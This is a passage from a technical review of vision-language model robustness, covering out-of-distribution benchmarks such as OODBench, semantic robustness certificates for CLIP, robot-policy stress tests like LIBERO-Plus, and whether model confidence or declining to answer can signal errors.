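Lin and colleagues also asked the models to work through the information step by step before answering. Accuracy on the hard set rose by 9 to 10 points for Gemini, InternVL2 and InternVL2.5, hardly changed for Qwen2.5-VL and fell by 5 points for Llama-3.2. On ordinary items, the prompt lowered accuracy by 14 points for GPT-4o, 18 for Llama-3.2 and 20 for LLaVA-NeXT.

The three models that improved on the hard set did not find noticeably more objects. Because half the correct answers are "yes", the accuracy on each type of question can be calculated from the published accuracy and recall. The arrows show the change with step-by-step prompting.

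| Model | "Does this image contain …?" | "Does this image not contain …?" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 65.9% → 65.1% | 61.2% → 81.8% |
| InternVL2-8B | 51.9% → 48.3% | 66.3% → 90.2% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 57.1% → 57.4% | 59.9% → 76.8% |

Nearly all the improvement was on the negated questions, so the extra steps seem to have helped these models understand the awkward wording rather than interpret the images. This matters for driving, where a model needs to detect pedestrians.

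Some of the losses may come from the scoring. The researchers looked for the word "yes" or "no" in each response. A long explanation can contain both words, which makes it easier to misread than a one-word answer.

### Whether the images are out-of-distribution

Lin and colleagues argue that the selected items are out-of-distribution for VLMs, not just difficult. One objection is that CLIP and BLIP-2 are related to the models under test. LLaVA-NeXT, for example, contains a CLIP encoder, so it is more likely to miss objects that CLIP misses.

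To check whether the choice of scoring models matters, the researchers repeated the selection on COCO with BLIP-2 and GroupViT, and then with GroupViT and LiT. GPT-4o's accuracy on the hard items was 73.7% with the original pair, 73.7% with BLIP-2 and GroupViT, and 75.9% with GroupViT and LiT. Accuracy also changed by no more than about 2 points for the three other VLMs tested. So the result doesn't depend much on CLIP in particular. But GroupViT and LiT also learned by matching images with texts, so this test can't rule out a weakness common to all such models.

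The more direct evidence comes from training data. The researchers applied their selection rules to COCO's training images and looked up these images in the training texts of 50 open models. They counted an image-object pair as familiar if any text about the image mentioned the object. For 49 models, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the share of familiar pairs was at most 5%. From this, they infer that the selected items would be out-of-distribution for at least 89% of comparable open models. With a limit of 2%, only 27 models passed, and the inferred minimum fell to 39%.

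This audit supports a narrower conclusion than the researchers draw. If no caption mentions the sofa behind a particular dog, the model has not learned about that sofa from the captions, but it may still have learned about thousands of similar sofas from other images. The audit also covers only COCO, so it gives no direct evidence about the street scenes.

The 50 models are not independent either. Thirteen are different sizes of InternVL2 and InternVL2.5, which makes the 89% estimate less certain than it looks. InternVL2 and InternVL2.5 are also the only models from the main test that the audit covers. A separate statistical comparison found that the items from COCO's training images closely resemble those from OODBench's own COCO images, which is good evidence that the audit's findings also apply to that part of the benchmark.

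For GPT-4o and Gemini, whose training data is secret, the only evidence is the loss itself. When the researchers shuffled the labels "ordinary" and "out-of-distribution" 2,000 times, no shuffle gave as large a loss as the real labels. This rules out chance, but the items may still just be difficult. The standard for a typical loss again came from two closely related open models, InternVL2 and InternVL2.5, and the allowed difference in accuracy was about 7 points.

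### A second way of selecting hard images

To show that their items are not simply hard, Lin and colleagues built another test set from COCO objects on which an object detector, YOLOv8, performed poorly. The table shows how many points of accuracy models lost on each set compared with ordinary COCO items.

| Model | Loss on OODBench's hard COCO items | Loss on the detector's hard items |
|---|---|---|
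| Gemini | 25.1 | 6.0 |
| InternVL2-8B | 27.7 | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 22.8 | 10.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 17.6 | 31.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 15.5 | 33.2 |

Only 206 of the 5,079 hard COCO objects in OODBench, about 4%, also appear in the detector's set. Across nine models, losses on the two sets correlated at −0.65, which was not quite statistically significant with so few models. Losses also varied less between models on OODBench than on the detector's set. The researchers conclude that OODBench captures a shift that affects all models, whereas the detector's items are merely hard examples of familiar data.

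The results also fit a simpler explanation. Two selectors with different weaknesses pick different images, so which VLMs do badly depends on the selector, as in the example of models A, B and C. Gemini seems far more robust than LLaVA-NeXT on one set of images and less robust on the other, so neither of Gemini's losses measures how it copes with unusual objects in general.

Even if one accepts the label, OODBench can't show which property causes the errors, because it pools inconspicuous objects with oddly shaped ones and doesn't separate their results. A distant car may be difficult because it is small in the image, and a folded umbrella because of its shape. Recording why each item was included would let researchers measure the performance loss for each property separately, and testing people on the same items would show which ones are fair.

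### An audit of 22 models

A wider comparison has both problems, selection and mixed causes. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on ImageNet-A, on photographs with misleading text and on generated animals in strange scenes. The models include versions of CLIP, BLIP-2 and SigLIP2, a newer contrastive model from Google. Six are versions of "robust CLIP", which is CLIP trained further to resist adversarial perturbations.

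The animal pictures come from prompts such as "two green dogs wearing clothes stretching on a foggy day". Jia and colleagues started with 20 prompts for each of ten animals. A program then combined and altered the prompts over eight rounds, favouring those whose pictures a classifier got wrong but CLIP still scored as similar to the correct animal. The final prompts caused errors in more than 84% of cases. Because these pictures were also selected for causing errors, scores on them don't measure how well models recognise green or clothed dogs in general.

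CLIP scored 38.25% on the animals, where guessing would give about 10%. This is one of the few exact figures in the text. The study presents most of its results as charts, so the order of the model families is clearer than the size of the differences between them. SigLIP2 did best overall. Jia and colleagues think more varied training data may be the reason, but they did not test this.

People might also misidentify some of these animals, as with other generated images, especially since the program searched for prompts that cause errors. The similarity check is a weak safeguard because it relies on CLIP rather than on people.

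**Hardened models.** Robust CLIP scored 34.17% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on photographs of objects with misleading labels attached, below standard CLIP on both. Hendrycks and colleagues had already found a small drop in ResNet-50 classifiers. Training these against pixel perturbations lowered their accuracy on ImageNet-A from 2.17% to 1.68%, a difference of about 37 photographs.

It is unclear how much the hardening harms CLIP. The fairest test would compare individual models before and after hardening, because averages across model families can also reflect differences in size and design. The finding is still a useful warning that a model described as robust may be less reliable on unusual photographs.

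**Segmentation.** In this task, a model has to mark the pixels that belong to an object. Jia and colleagues measured the result by intersection over union:

IoU = area in both the marked region and the true region / area in either region

If a model marks 120 pixels, the true object has 100 and the two regions share 80, the IoU is 80/140, or 57%. Performance fell considerably on the generated animals and on pictures with added text. SigLIP2 again did best, while BLIP-2 did poorly on both ImageNet-A and the animals. Another program produced the "true" regions for these two sets, so some apparent errors may be that program's mistakes.

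Accuracy also fell when models answered questions about the difficult images, though SigLIP2's was the most stable. The image encoders can't answer questions on their own, so the researchers paired SigLIP2 with a modern language model, Gemma 2, and CLIP with an older type of network for processing the question. SigLIP2's advantage in this task may therefore come partly from its language model. GPT-4o generated the questions and answers for ImageNet-A and the animal images, which adds a possible source of error.

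Jia and colleagues also switched off CLIP's attention heads one at a time to find the cause of its errors. A few heads had a large effect on accuracy for pictures with misleading text. The researchers found no such consistent pattern for ImageNet-A or the generated animals, so removing a few heads is unlikely to fix the errors on those images.

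## Calculating how far a property can change before the prediction flips

A test set contains only some of the forms an object can take. A dumpling can be slightly triangular, very triangular or anything in between, and a model that labels ten photographs correctly may still mislabel an eleventh. Robustness certification proves that a prediction stays the same over a range of changes.

Yang and colleagues presented a method of this kind at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, for changes that a user describes in words. In one of their examples, CLIP labels a photograph "gyoza". As the method moves the photograph's embedding towards "triangular gyoza", the label stays the same for the first 77% of the way, then changes to "samosa". The method doesn't require any real or generated pictures of triangular gyoza.

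The method suits models that compare embeddings, as CLIP does in zero-shot classification, but does not cover generative VLMs, whose free-text answers don't come from a single comparison of similarities. Yang and colleagues ran their experiments on one version of CLIP, ViT-B/16.

### From two prompts to a path

The user writes two prompts that differ only in the property of interest, such as "A photo of gyoza" and "A photo of triangular gyoza". The text encoder turns them into embeddings u₁ and u₂. These point in different directions, so their weighted sums form a plane.

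The plane has two perpendicular axes. The first, e₁, is u₁. The second, e₂, is what remains of u₂ after removing its component along u₁, scaled to length 1. It represents what the word "triangular" adds to the text. The rest of the wording has to stay the same because any other difference between the prompts would also affect the plane.

The method then splits the image embedding z into a part that lies in the plane and a remainder at right angles to it:

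z = z_plane + z_rest

Only z_plane affects the similarity to the two prompts. The remainder should hold everything else about the picture, such as the lighting and the table, and it stays fixed while z_plane rotates. If r is the length of z_plane, the embedding at angle φ is

z(φ) = r (cos φ · e₁ + sin φ · e₂) + z_rest

The angle φ is the semantic extent. At the starting value of φ, z(φ) is the original image embedding. Rotating the embedding towards e₂ makes it more "triangular" without changing its length.

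Triangularity has no natural scale, so the user has to decide where the range ends. The range ends at the direction of the second prompt in the text-specified version, and at the angle of a reference photograph with the property in the image-specified version. Yang and colleagues rescale each range to run from 0 to 1, which is how they get 0.77 for the gyoza. The same value for another property could mean a much larger or smaller rotation.

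CLIP prefers class c to class d as long as the image is more similar to the text for c. The difference between the two similarities is the margin:

m(φ) = ⟨z(φ), u_c − u_d⟩ = A cos φ + B sin φ + C

The three constants are

- A = r ⟨e₁, u_c − u_d⟩
- B = r ⟨e₂, u_c − u_d⟩
- C = ⟨z_rest, u_c − u_d⟩

A prediction can flip only where a margin is zero, and the formula gives those points exactly. The first two terms add up to a single wave of height R = √(A² + B²), so the margin is zero when

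cos(φ − ψ) = −C / R

where ψ is the angle of the point (A, B). If C is larger than R in absolute value, the equation has no solution and the two classes never change places.

A program solves the equation for every pair of classes, or 5,050 pairs for the 101 dishes in the Food101 dataset. It sorts the solutions and checks which class scores highest in each interval between them. The prediction stays the same at many of the solutions because only two lower-scoring classes swap ranks there.

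### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Let c be "gyoza" and d be "samosa", with A = 0.06, B = −0.08 and C = 0.02, and let φ run from 0 to 60 degrees. The margin is

m(φ) = 0.06 cos φ − 0.08 sin φ + 0.02

Here R = 0.1 and ψ = −53.1°, so the prediction flips where cos(φ + 53.1°) = −0.2. This gives φ + 53.1° = 101.5°, or φ = 48.4°. The table uses one set of similarities that fits these constants.

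| φ | Similarity to "gyoza" | Similarity to "samosa" | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.300 | 0.220 | 0.080 |
| 30° | 0.260 | 0.228 | 0.032 |
| 36.9° | 0.240 | 0.220 | 0.020 |
| 48.4° | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0 |
| 60° | 0.150 | 0.169 | −0.019 |

The prediction is stable for 48.4/60, or 81%, of the range. Yang and colleagues call this share the prediction invariance probability. It is the probability that the prediction stays the same for an angle drawn uniformly from the range. This is different from the probability that CLIP will correctly label the next triangular gyoza, because real photographs may cluster at one end of the range.

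The calculation so far assumes that text describes the change in the image perfectly. To allow for a mismatch, Yang and colleagues let the true embedding lie anywhere within a distance δ of z(φ). By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the inner product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths, so the mismatch can change the margin by at most

δ × ‖u_c − u_d‖

In the example, the two class texts have a similarity of 0.8, so they are 0.63 apart, and a budget of δ = 0.032 gives a tolerance of 0.02. "Gyoza" is now certain only up to 36.9 degrees, or 61% of the range, where its margin exceeds 0.02. Beyond that angle, the calculation does not determine which class the model predicts, because "samosa" never leads by more than 0.02.

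### Tests on generated and real sequences

To test whether the calculated path resembles a real change, Yang and colleagues compared it with sequences of images in which a property gradually increased. They had multimodal language models generate some of these sequences, such as one of a samosa changing from triangular to round, and discarded pictures with obvious flaws or unintended changes. They assembled others from photographs in eight existing datasets.

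For each sequence, they fitted an arc to the image embeddings and calculated the share of the arc that kept the original prediction. They then took the absolute difference between this share and the share for the calculated path. If the prediction holds for 70% of the arc and 81% of the path, the discrepancy is 11 percentage points. The measure does not depend on which class replaces the original one.

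The baseline was ExactLine, which Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) developed in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* to find every change of prediction on a straight line between two inputs. Moving along such a line between two pictures cross-fades them, so the midpoint between a triangular samosa and a round one shows two faint, overlapping samosas rather than one with rounded corners. This makes ExactLine a weak baseline for changes of shape. It was also designed for networks made of piecewise-linear operations, which ViT-B/16 is not, and Yang and colleagues don't explain how they adapted it.

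The table shows the mean discrepancies for shape and style, where lower is better.

| Property and images | ExactLine | Text-specified | Image-specified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape, generated flowers | 19.3% | 8.7% | 6.6% |
| Shape, photographs of flowers | 23.5% | 10.3% | 8.7% |
| Shape, photographs of food | 14.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Style, photographs and drawings of objects (Caltech101) | 10.5% | 11.9% | 7.8% |

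For size, the discrepancy was 18.5% with ExactLine and 8.1% with the image-specified version. Both figures come from a collection of textures, so "size" probably refers to the size of parts of a pattern, such as dots. They are not evidence about objects that take up little of an image.

The image-specified version was never worse than ExactLine. The text-specified version was slightly worse on style, on the backgrounds of aircraft (14.9% compared with 13.0%) and on the colour of generated food (9.6% compared with 9.3%). Both versions had large discrepancies, about 27%, on the viewpoint of aircraft.

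The two zeros for the shape of food may mean only that no predictions flipped. If the original prediction holds along the whole arc and the whole calculated path, both shares are 100% and the discrepancy is zero. A method that never moved the embedding would also score zero. If no predictions flipped on the photographs, ExactLine's 14.7% means that its cross-fades caused flips that the photographs did not. A zero is then evidence that a method avoids false flips, but not that it can locate real ones. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this. The image-specified version scored zero in 8 of the 24 comparisons on real photographs.

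The way the real sequences were built also favours the method. Yang and colleagues grouped the photographs by their CLIP embeddings, ranked the groups by similarity to the prompts, and then picked representative pictures by hand. The same embeddings therefore influenced both the reference sequence and the path under test. A more independent test would have people order the photographs without using CLIP.

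### A path, not every triangular gyoza

The certificate is exact for the path. CLIP's rule gives z(φ) the same label at every angle in a certified interval. But another photograph of triangular gyoza will also differ in lighting, plate and camera angle, so its embedding will have a different remainder and lie off the path. There may also be no image whose embedding is z(φ).

The formula is also limited because, apart from the length r, the constants A and B depend only on text embeddings. If the text encoder associates triangular food with samosas, the path will lead towards "samosa" whether or not the image encoder reacts to triangular dumplings in the same way. The certificate therefore describes an association in CLIP's text embeddings, and tests on images are needed to check whether it also holds for photographs.

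Yang and colleagues offer some evidence that similarity can measure the strength of a property. In four datasets, they took the direction from the average image embedding of one class to that of another and sorted new images along it. The share of images from the second class rose steadily along this direction. Because the direction came from images, the result supports ordering images by similarity more than it supports using text in place of images. In a separate test, they ranked prompts by text similarity and by similarity to an image. The two rankings agreed closely for some images in every group of prompts, but the agreement varied.

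Prompts that mention more than one object may cause problems. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) argues that when CLIP compares images with texts, it largely ignores which words belong together. With "triangular gyoza on a round plate", CLIP might therefore not distinguish which object is triangular. This matters little for "triangular gyoza", which mentions only one object.

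A flip on the path may also not be an error, because people might switch to "samosa" at the same point, and the calculation includes no human answers to check this against. A stable prediction can be wrong too. If CLIP mislabels the original photograph, the certificate shows how far the property can change before the wrong label does. Yang and colleagues advise against treating their results as guarantees for arbitrary real-world changes or for safety-critical use.

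### The gap between image and text embeddings

CLIP's embeddings of matching images and texts are far apart, which makes it riskier to describe a visual change in words. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Mind the Gap* that image and text embeddings occupy separate regions, and named this the modality gap. The centres of CLIP's two regions are 0.82 apart, on a sphere with a radius of 1.

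The separation exists before training, because each randomly initialised encoder maps its inputs into its own narrow cone, and training preserves it. When Liang and colleagues started a model with almost no gap (0.04), training widened the gap to 0.75. The contrastive loss is low when a picture is closer to its own caption than to other captions, which is possible even if all the captions are far away. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) argues that contrastive training produces the gap even under idealised conditions. *The Geometric Mechanics of Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) found the gap in all the pretrained CLIP variants it tested, and *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) found it in SigLIP and SigLIP2.

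Matching pairs are even further apart than the centres. *Modest-Align* (2025) reports CLIP similarities for 566,747 pairs of images and captions from COCO, with a mean of 0.305. The distance between two vectors of length 1 is

distance = √(2 − 2 × similarity)

A similarity of 0.305 corresponds to a distance of about 1.18. All the COCO pairs had a similarity below 0.5, so each image was at a distance of more than 1 from its matching caption. The same was true of about 3 million pairs from three other collections.

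Measurements on another CLIP version, ViT-B/32, are similar. *CLIPScore* (2021), a method for rating captions, multiplies the similarities by 2.5 to spread them over a range from about 0 to 1. Before this scaling, they generally fell between roughly 0 and 0.4, according to a passage quoted in *Faster Diffusion* (2023). Even a similarity of 0.4 corresponds to a distance of 1.10.

These distances are too large for the certificate. Yang and colleagues define the budget δ as an upper limit on the distance between any matching image and text, so for CLIP it would have to be above 1. But z(φ) has length 1, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality therefore limits the margin to

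m(φ) ≤ ‖u_c − u_d‖

A prediction can be certified only if its margin is greater than δ × ‖u_c − u_d‖. This is impossible if δ is 1 or more, whatever the image, property or classes.

In practice, much smaller budgets are enough to prevent any prediction from being certified. The largest margin in the worked example is 0.08, which a budget of 0.13 would cancel. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives an idea of real margins for the version of CLIP that Yang and colleagues used. It compared each image's similarity to a correct caption with its similarity to a caption with one wrong detail. The correct caption led by 0.037 when the wrong detail was the object, 0.015 when it was a colour and 0.004 when it was a number. If the two texts are 0.5 apart, a budget of 0.074 is enough to cancel a lead of 0.037.

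Yang and colleagues state that their bound can become conservative when the modality gap is large. It certifies nothing at the published distances. They chose a range of budgets for the mismatch instead of measuring it, which would have required more annotation. Within the certified angles, the prediction stayed the same for nearly all the mismatches they sampled. The theorem already guarantees this if the budget is right, so the test checks the calculation but doesn't show which budget is realistic.

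A budget based on matching pairs is probably too pessimistic, though. It assumes that the whole mismatch points in the worst direction, from one class text towards the other, but part of the mismatch is an offset common to all images. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) subtracted the average image embedding from the images and the average text embedding from the texts, and found that this aligned the two groups. The offset of 0.82 accounts for about half of the mean squared distance between matching COCO pairs (0.67 of 1.39), if the measurements are comparable. Removing it would leave a typical distance of about 0.85, which is still many times too large.

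The path also starts from an image embedding, so the remainder z_rest already contains much of the offset. The distance from the path to real images may therefore be more relevant than the distance from images to texts. In the gyoza example, the photographs closest to the end of the path had a similarity of at most 0.92, which puts them about 0.40 away. This distance is only a rough indication, because the photographs show other food, mostly samosas, rather than the original dumplings in a new shape. But 0.40 is about three times the budget that would cancel the largest margin in the worked example.

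Measuring the error in the margin itself would be more useful. Researchers could photograph the same dumplings before and after reshaping them and compare the real margin with the calculated one. An error of up to 0.02 would shorten the stable range in the worked example from 48.4 to 36.9 degrees, however far apart the embeddings were. These measurements would give a tolerance for particular kinds of images and changes, but not a guarantee for all of them.

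Yang and colleagues suggest correcting the modality gap before certification, but this may also change the classifier. When Liang and colleagues shifted CLIP's embeddings, widening the gap raised accuracy on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, from 90.1% to 90.8%, while narrowing it raised accuracy on satellite images from 54.1% to 56.5%. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) concludes that the effect of such changes depends on how a system uses the embeddings. A certificate for a corrected model would not apply to the original CLIP if the correction changed any of its predictions.

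Larger models may need less correction. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) found that the gap shrinks fairly steadily as either encoder grows, though it rises slightly in some of the largest models. But accuracy did not follow the same pattern, so a smaller gap does not necessarily mean a better classifier.

### Pixel changes and generated images

Certificates for pixel changes don't need a text description of the change. A common method, randomized smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of an image and returns the model's most frequent answer. If that answer has a large enough majority, no pixel change below a certain size can change it. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) provides such certificates for CLIP and SigLIP 2. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, by Seferis, Wu and colleagues, extends the method to generative VLMs by sorting their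 answers into categories, such as harmful and harmless.

These guarantees cover every image within the permitted distance, not just those on one path, but that distance is too small to include a reshaped gyoza. Some certificates described as "semantic" are similarly narrow. *COMMIT*, for example, certifies the combined sensors of self-driving cars against changes such as rotation and shifting.

Generative models allow certificates for more complex changes. *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (2020) introduced ApproxLine. In its example, a network encodes pictures of a head seen from two angles, and a line between the two codes represents the views in between. ApproxLine follows the line through the decoder, which turns codes back into pictures, and then through a classifier. It calculates either exact limits on the classifier's answers or limits that hold with a stated probability.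 *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) uses smoothing instead. It certifies predictions against every change to a generator's codes below a certain size, and against changes to a limited number of the named concepts that a classifier bases its prediction on.

The generator has to learn each property from examples, and the certificate covers only pictures that the generator can produce. Yang and colleagues need no generator and can try any property that a prompt can describe. However, a decoder can display the picture at any point on its path, so people can check whether it still shows the same object. Yang and colleagues' embedding at φ = 0.77 has no picture, so people can look only at photographs with similar embeddings.

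## Use outside the laboratory: robots, driving and warning signs of error

Unlike a model answering a benchmark question about one picture, a robot acts on a long series of pictures, and each movement changes what its cameras show next. Many recent robots run on vision-language-action (VLA) models, which developers usually make by training a VLM further on recorded robot movements so that it produces movements instead of words. Researchers usually measure the success rate, the share of attempts in which the robot completes its task. They run most of these tests in simulation, where they can change one thing and repeat the attempt thousands of times.

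### Robots in simulation

LIBERO is a set of simulated tabletop tasks, such as putting a can of soup in a basket. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed seven aspects of these tasks one at a time and tested ten control programs, or policies. The table gives the success rates of two policies and the average drop in success rate across all ten, in percentage points.

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | Mean loss, ten policies |
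|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 94.2% | – |
| Camera | 59.7% | 15.8% | 62.1 |
| Robot's starting pose | 37.2% | 6.6% | 60.1 |
| Image noise and blur | 76.7% | 79.4% | 39.8 |
| Layout of objects | 77.1% | 70.4% | 29.7 |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% | 29.6 |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% | 25.3 |
| Background textures | 92.4% | 78.5% | 23.1 |

None of these changes alters the object the robot has to pick up, so the table contains no direct evidence about unusual shapes or surfaces. It may contain some about size, because some of the changes move the camera up to twice as far from the scene, which shrinks an object to about a quarter of its former area in the image. However, the average combines these with changes in camera angle. Doubling the camera's distance is a large change for a policy trained with a fixed camera, although Fei and colleagues describe their changes as modest.

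Newer policies lose much less. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports that its own policy scored 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus, compared with 98.2% on the original tasks. Changed viewpoints and large rearrangements remain difficult for this policy. π0.5, the successor to π0, scored 2.1 points lower on LIBERO-Plus. Another policy, tested in *RoboSeed* (2026), fell from 96.75% to 80.03% without extra training for the changed conditions.

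Extra training helps most when it includes the relevant kind of change, much as adding drawings helped CLIP. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations. This raised its success rate from 55.6% to 92.8% when the camera changed, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% when the starting pose changed.

### Recognising the object or remembering its place

A policy can be insensitive to a change because it ignores the relevant information. When Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one group of tasks. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the soup, success fell almost to zero, and the robot still tended to go for the soup. Several policies performed well when objects were added but failed much more often when the target had moved.

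*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) describes policies that carried out the usual grasping movement after the target had been replaced or even removed, but cautions that this doesn't prove memorisation. A robot that reaches for a remembered position would succeed with a cup in an unfamiliar colour even if it didn't recognise the cup, so a test with recoloured objects needs a control in which the object is moved or missing.

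LIBERO-Pro2.0 tests 17 policies under 22 changes made before an attempt and 20 made during it. The policies succeeded in 63.8–98.5% of unchanged attempts. With changes made beforehand, their average success rates were 33.9–71.2%. These averages combine changes in objects' appearance with changes in camera settings, delays and other conditions, so they don't show how much an unusual appearance alone lowers success.

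Some combinations of changes seem to have been far more harmful than either change alone. Five policies each succeeded in at least 69% of attempts under either of two changes alone, but in only 9–13% when both applied. The paper presents this as a collapse of robustness, but it may instead mean that the combination made most of the tasks impossible. The evaluation uses eight tasks, so a policy that always completed one and never the other seven would score 12.5%, which is close to all five results. The six rounds of human checks covered 1,648 task versions, about the number of single changes, so they apparently did not include the combinations.

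### Changing the object itself

*THE COLOSSEUM* (Pumacay, Thomason and Duan, 2024) varied the colour, texture and size of simulated objects, as well as their surroundings. The success rates of five earlier policies fell by 30–50% across these changes. The three most harmful factors were the target object's colour, the lighting and the number of distracting objects.

In a successor study, *Colosseum V2*, Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested a modern VLA model, π0.5, and a smaller policy called ACT. ACT has no pretraining on web images and uses CLIP only to encode the instruction. The researchers trained both on 28 simulated tasks for one-armed and two-armed robots, with 100 ordinary demonstrations per task, then ran 200 attempts for each combination of task and change.

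| Type of change | ACT, one arm / two arms | π0.5, one arm / two arms |
|---|---|---|
| All visual changes, average loss | 28.6% / 29.1% | 7.7% / 9.9% |
| Random starting positions, average loss | 21.8% / 40.9% | 12.9% / 51.4% |
| No change, success rate | 29.2% / 44.5% | 21.2% / 12.6% |

The visual average includes lighting, the table, the background, distracting objects and the camera, as well as the colour and texture of objects. Morgan and colleagues suggest that π0.5 lost less because of its larger image encoder and its pretraining on web data. This is plausible, but the two policies differ in many other ways. π0.5 also completed few tasks to begin with, so its small visual losses don't show that it is reliable.

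Changing the size of the manipulated object had little effect or even helped, because a larger banana, for example, is easier to scoop up. This is compatible with the losses on small objects in visual questions, since size in a robot test affects how hard an object is to grip as well as how many image patches it covers. An experiment would have to move the camera and keep the object the same to isolate the visual effect.

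Weight creates a similar problem. In *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (2026), when simulated robots handled objects that were heavier and looked different, success fell from 93% to 74% for π0-FAST, a variant of π0, and from 90% to 77% for π0.5. Some of that loss may come from the weight. When the instruction described the heavier object instead of the object looking different, most of the loss came from the new wording, since rewording the instruction at normal weight caused nearly as large a loss.

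### Physical robots

*Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) reports laboratory trials with real robots on four tasks: cleaning a dish, putting a sponge in a pot, unzipping a bag and folding shorts. π0 succeeded in about 72% of standard attempts. With unfamiliar objects, its success rate fell by about 14 percentage points, while ACT's fell from 48% to 5%. Two other VLA models, OpenVLA and RDT-1B, succeeded in only about 13% of standard attempts and 6–7% under changed conditions.

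Moving the objects lowered π0's performance by only about 5%, so unfamiliar objects were the greater difficulty in these trials. But a new bag or pair of shorts can differ from the old one in colour, shape, size, stiffness and weight at once. A robot that fails to unzip the bag may have recognised the zip but pulled it at the wrong angle.

Morgan and colleagues also compared their simulation with a real robot. They trained ACT on five tasks and ran 20 attempts at each task under each of seven conditions (700 in total), including changed object size and changed object colour. Simulated success rates accounted for about half the variation in the real ones (R² = 0.49). When the researchers expressed each result relative to the same task without changes, simulation and reality differed by an average of 12.3 points. This is accurate enough to detect a change that halves the success rate, but too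 imprecise to confirm a loss as small as π0.5's average of 8–10%. The comparison did not include a VLA model.

### Recorded driving scenes and medical scans

Driving tests often use recorded images. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025) presents DriveBench, which uses 200 frames from the driving dataset DriveLM. The questions ask what is on the road, what will happen next and what the car should do. The benchmark also includes degraded versions of the images, and some questions mention the degradation. These tests focus more on camera image quality than on the appearance of road users. OODBench's street scenes, by contrast, include objects selected because CLIP and BLIP-2 had trouble with them.

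Accuracy on such frames doesn't measure how often a model would make mistakes while driving. The DriveBench team chose frames to balance the correct answers, which makes it harder for a model to score well by always giving a common answer such as "Going Ahead", but also changes the mix of situations. The frames come from DriveLM's training set, which could favour any model trained on that dataset. Recorded frames also don't change in response to the model's answers, whereas a car that brakes late gets closer to a pedestrian and receives a different next image.

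Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, tested CLIP and two similar models, SigLIP and ALIGN, on recorded images from six fields, including driving and medicine. Their software, DeepBench, uses GPT-4o to identify the distortions likely in each field, then applies them to the images. CLIP was the most robust overall and ALIGN the least, though SigLIP did relatively well in some fields.

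The driving and medical tasks are much simpler than the work in those fields. For driving, the researchers cropped each image around one object, and the model chose between car, person, tram and truck. Cropping removes most of the difficulty of finding a small pedestrian in a busy street. For medicine, the model had to identify the type of scan, such as a chest X-ray or a breast ultrasound, which doesn't test whether it can find a tumour.

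Computed distortions also can't replace a comparison between hospitals. Two hospitals may differ in their scanners and in their patients' ages and diseases. If a model is less accurate at one of them, any of these differences could be the cause. Imaging the same patients on both scanners would isolate the scanner's effect.

### Tracing a failure to an object's appearance

Investigators of a single accident face the same problem. Suppose a delivery robot drives into a folded umbrella on a pavement at dusk. The umbrella has an unusual outline, but it is also small in the image, poorly lit and partly hidden by a bench. To blame its shape, investigators would need to know whether the robot would have stopped for an open umbrella in the same place and light. They can test this only if the robot stored its images and the operator kept the exact version of the model. If the robot did recognise the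 umbrella, the fault may lie in its steering or brakes.

Accident reports have a different weakness. They leave out encounters that ended without an accident, so they don't show how common each kind of object is. Suppose 40% of a robot's collisions involve oddly shaped objects. If such objects make up 5% of all the objects the robot meets, it hits them at eight times the average rate (0.40/0.05), but if they make up 40%, it hits them at the average rate. Tu and colleagues could compare error rates for ten factors because annotators had described every photograph, including those that the models labelled correctly.

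### Confidence as a warning

In LIBERO-Pro2.0's simulations, some robots paused after an unexpected change during a task. Pausing raised average success by 19 to 28 points for four of five policies, bringing it close to their rates without any change, but lowered it by about 16 points for OpenVLA-OFT. To pause a robot in time, an operator would first have to know that something was wrong, and the model's confidence is an obvious signal to check.

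A model's confidence usually means the probability it assigns to its own answer. In *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, Mohammad and Younis (2026) altered photographs by pasting on sentences that denied the presence of a visible object. The misled models still had a mean confidence of 0.86, compared with 0.94 on unaltered images. Because the difference is so small, a low-confidence alarm sensitive enough to catch most of these errors would probably also interrupt many correct answers.

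Confidence was more informative about errors in which models report objects that a scene suggests but does not contain, such as a remote control in a living room that has none. Mohammad and Younis asked 18 models about such objects. A score based on confidence closely matched the ranking of the models by how often they made this error (rank correlation 0.88). On photographs with misleading handwritten stickers, the correlation over 30 models was only 0.43. Both figures compare whole models, so even the higher one doesn't mean that confidence reliably separates one model's right answers from its wrong ones. The experiments didn't cover oddly shaped or drawn objects.

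### Answering and declining

A model can also warn its user by declining to answer. This is useful only if the model still answers when the picture contains enough information. *MMOOC* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on both abilities with over 41,000 image-question pairs.

The benchmark has eight types of shift. In three, the question is still answerable: it contains a false or irrelevant premise, only part of it has an answer, or it doesn't fit the scene but still asks about something visible. In the other five, the model should decline:

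- The image or the question is ambiguous.
- The question assumes something that the image does not support, such as an object that isn't there.
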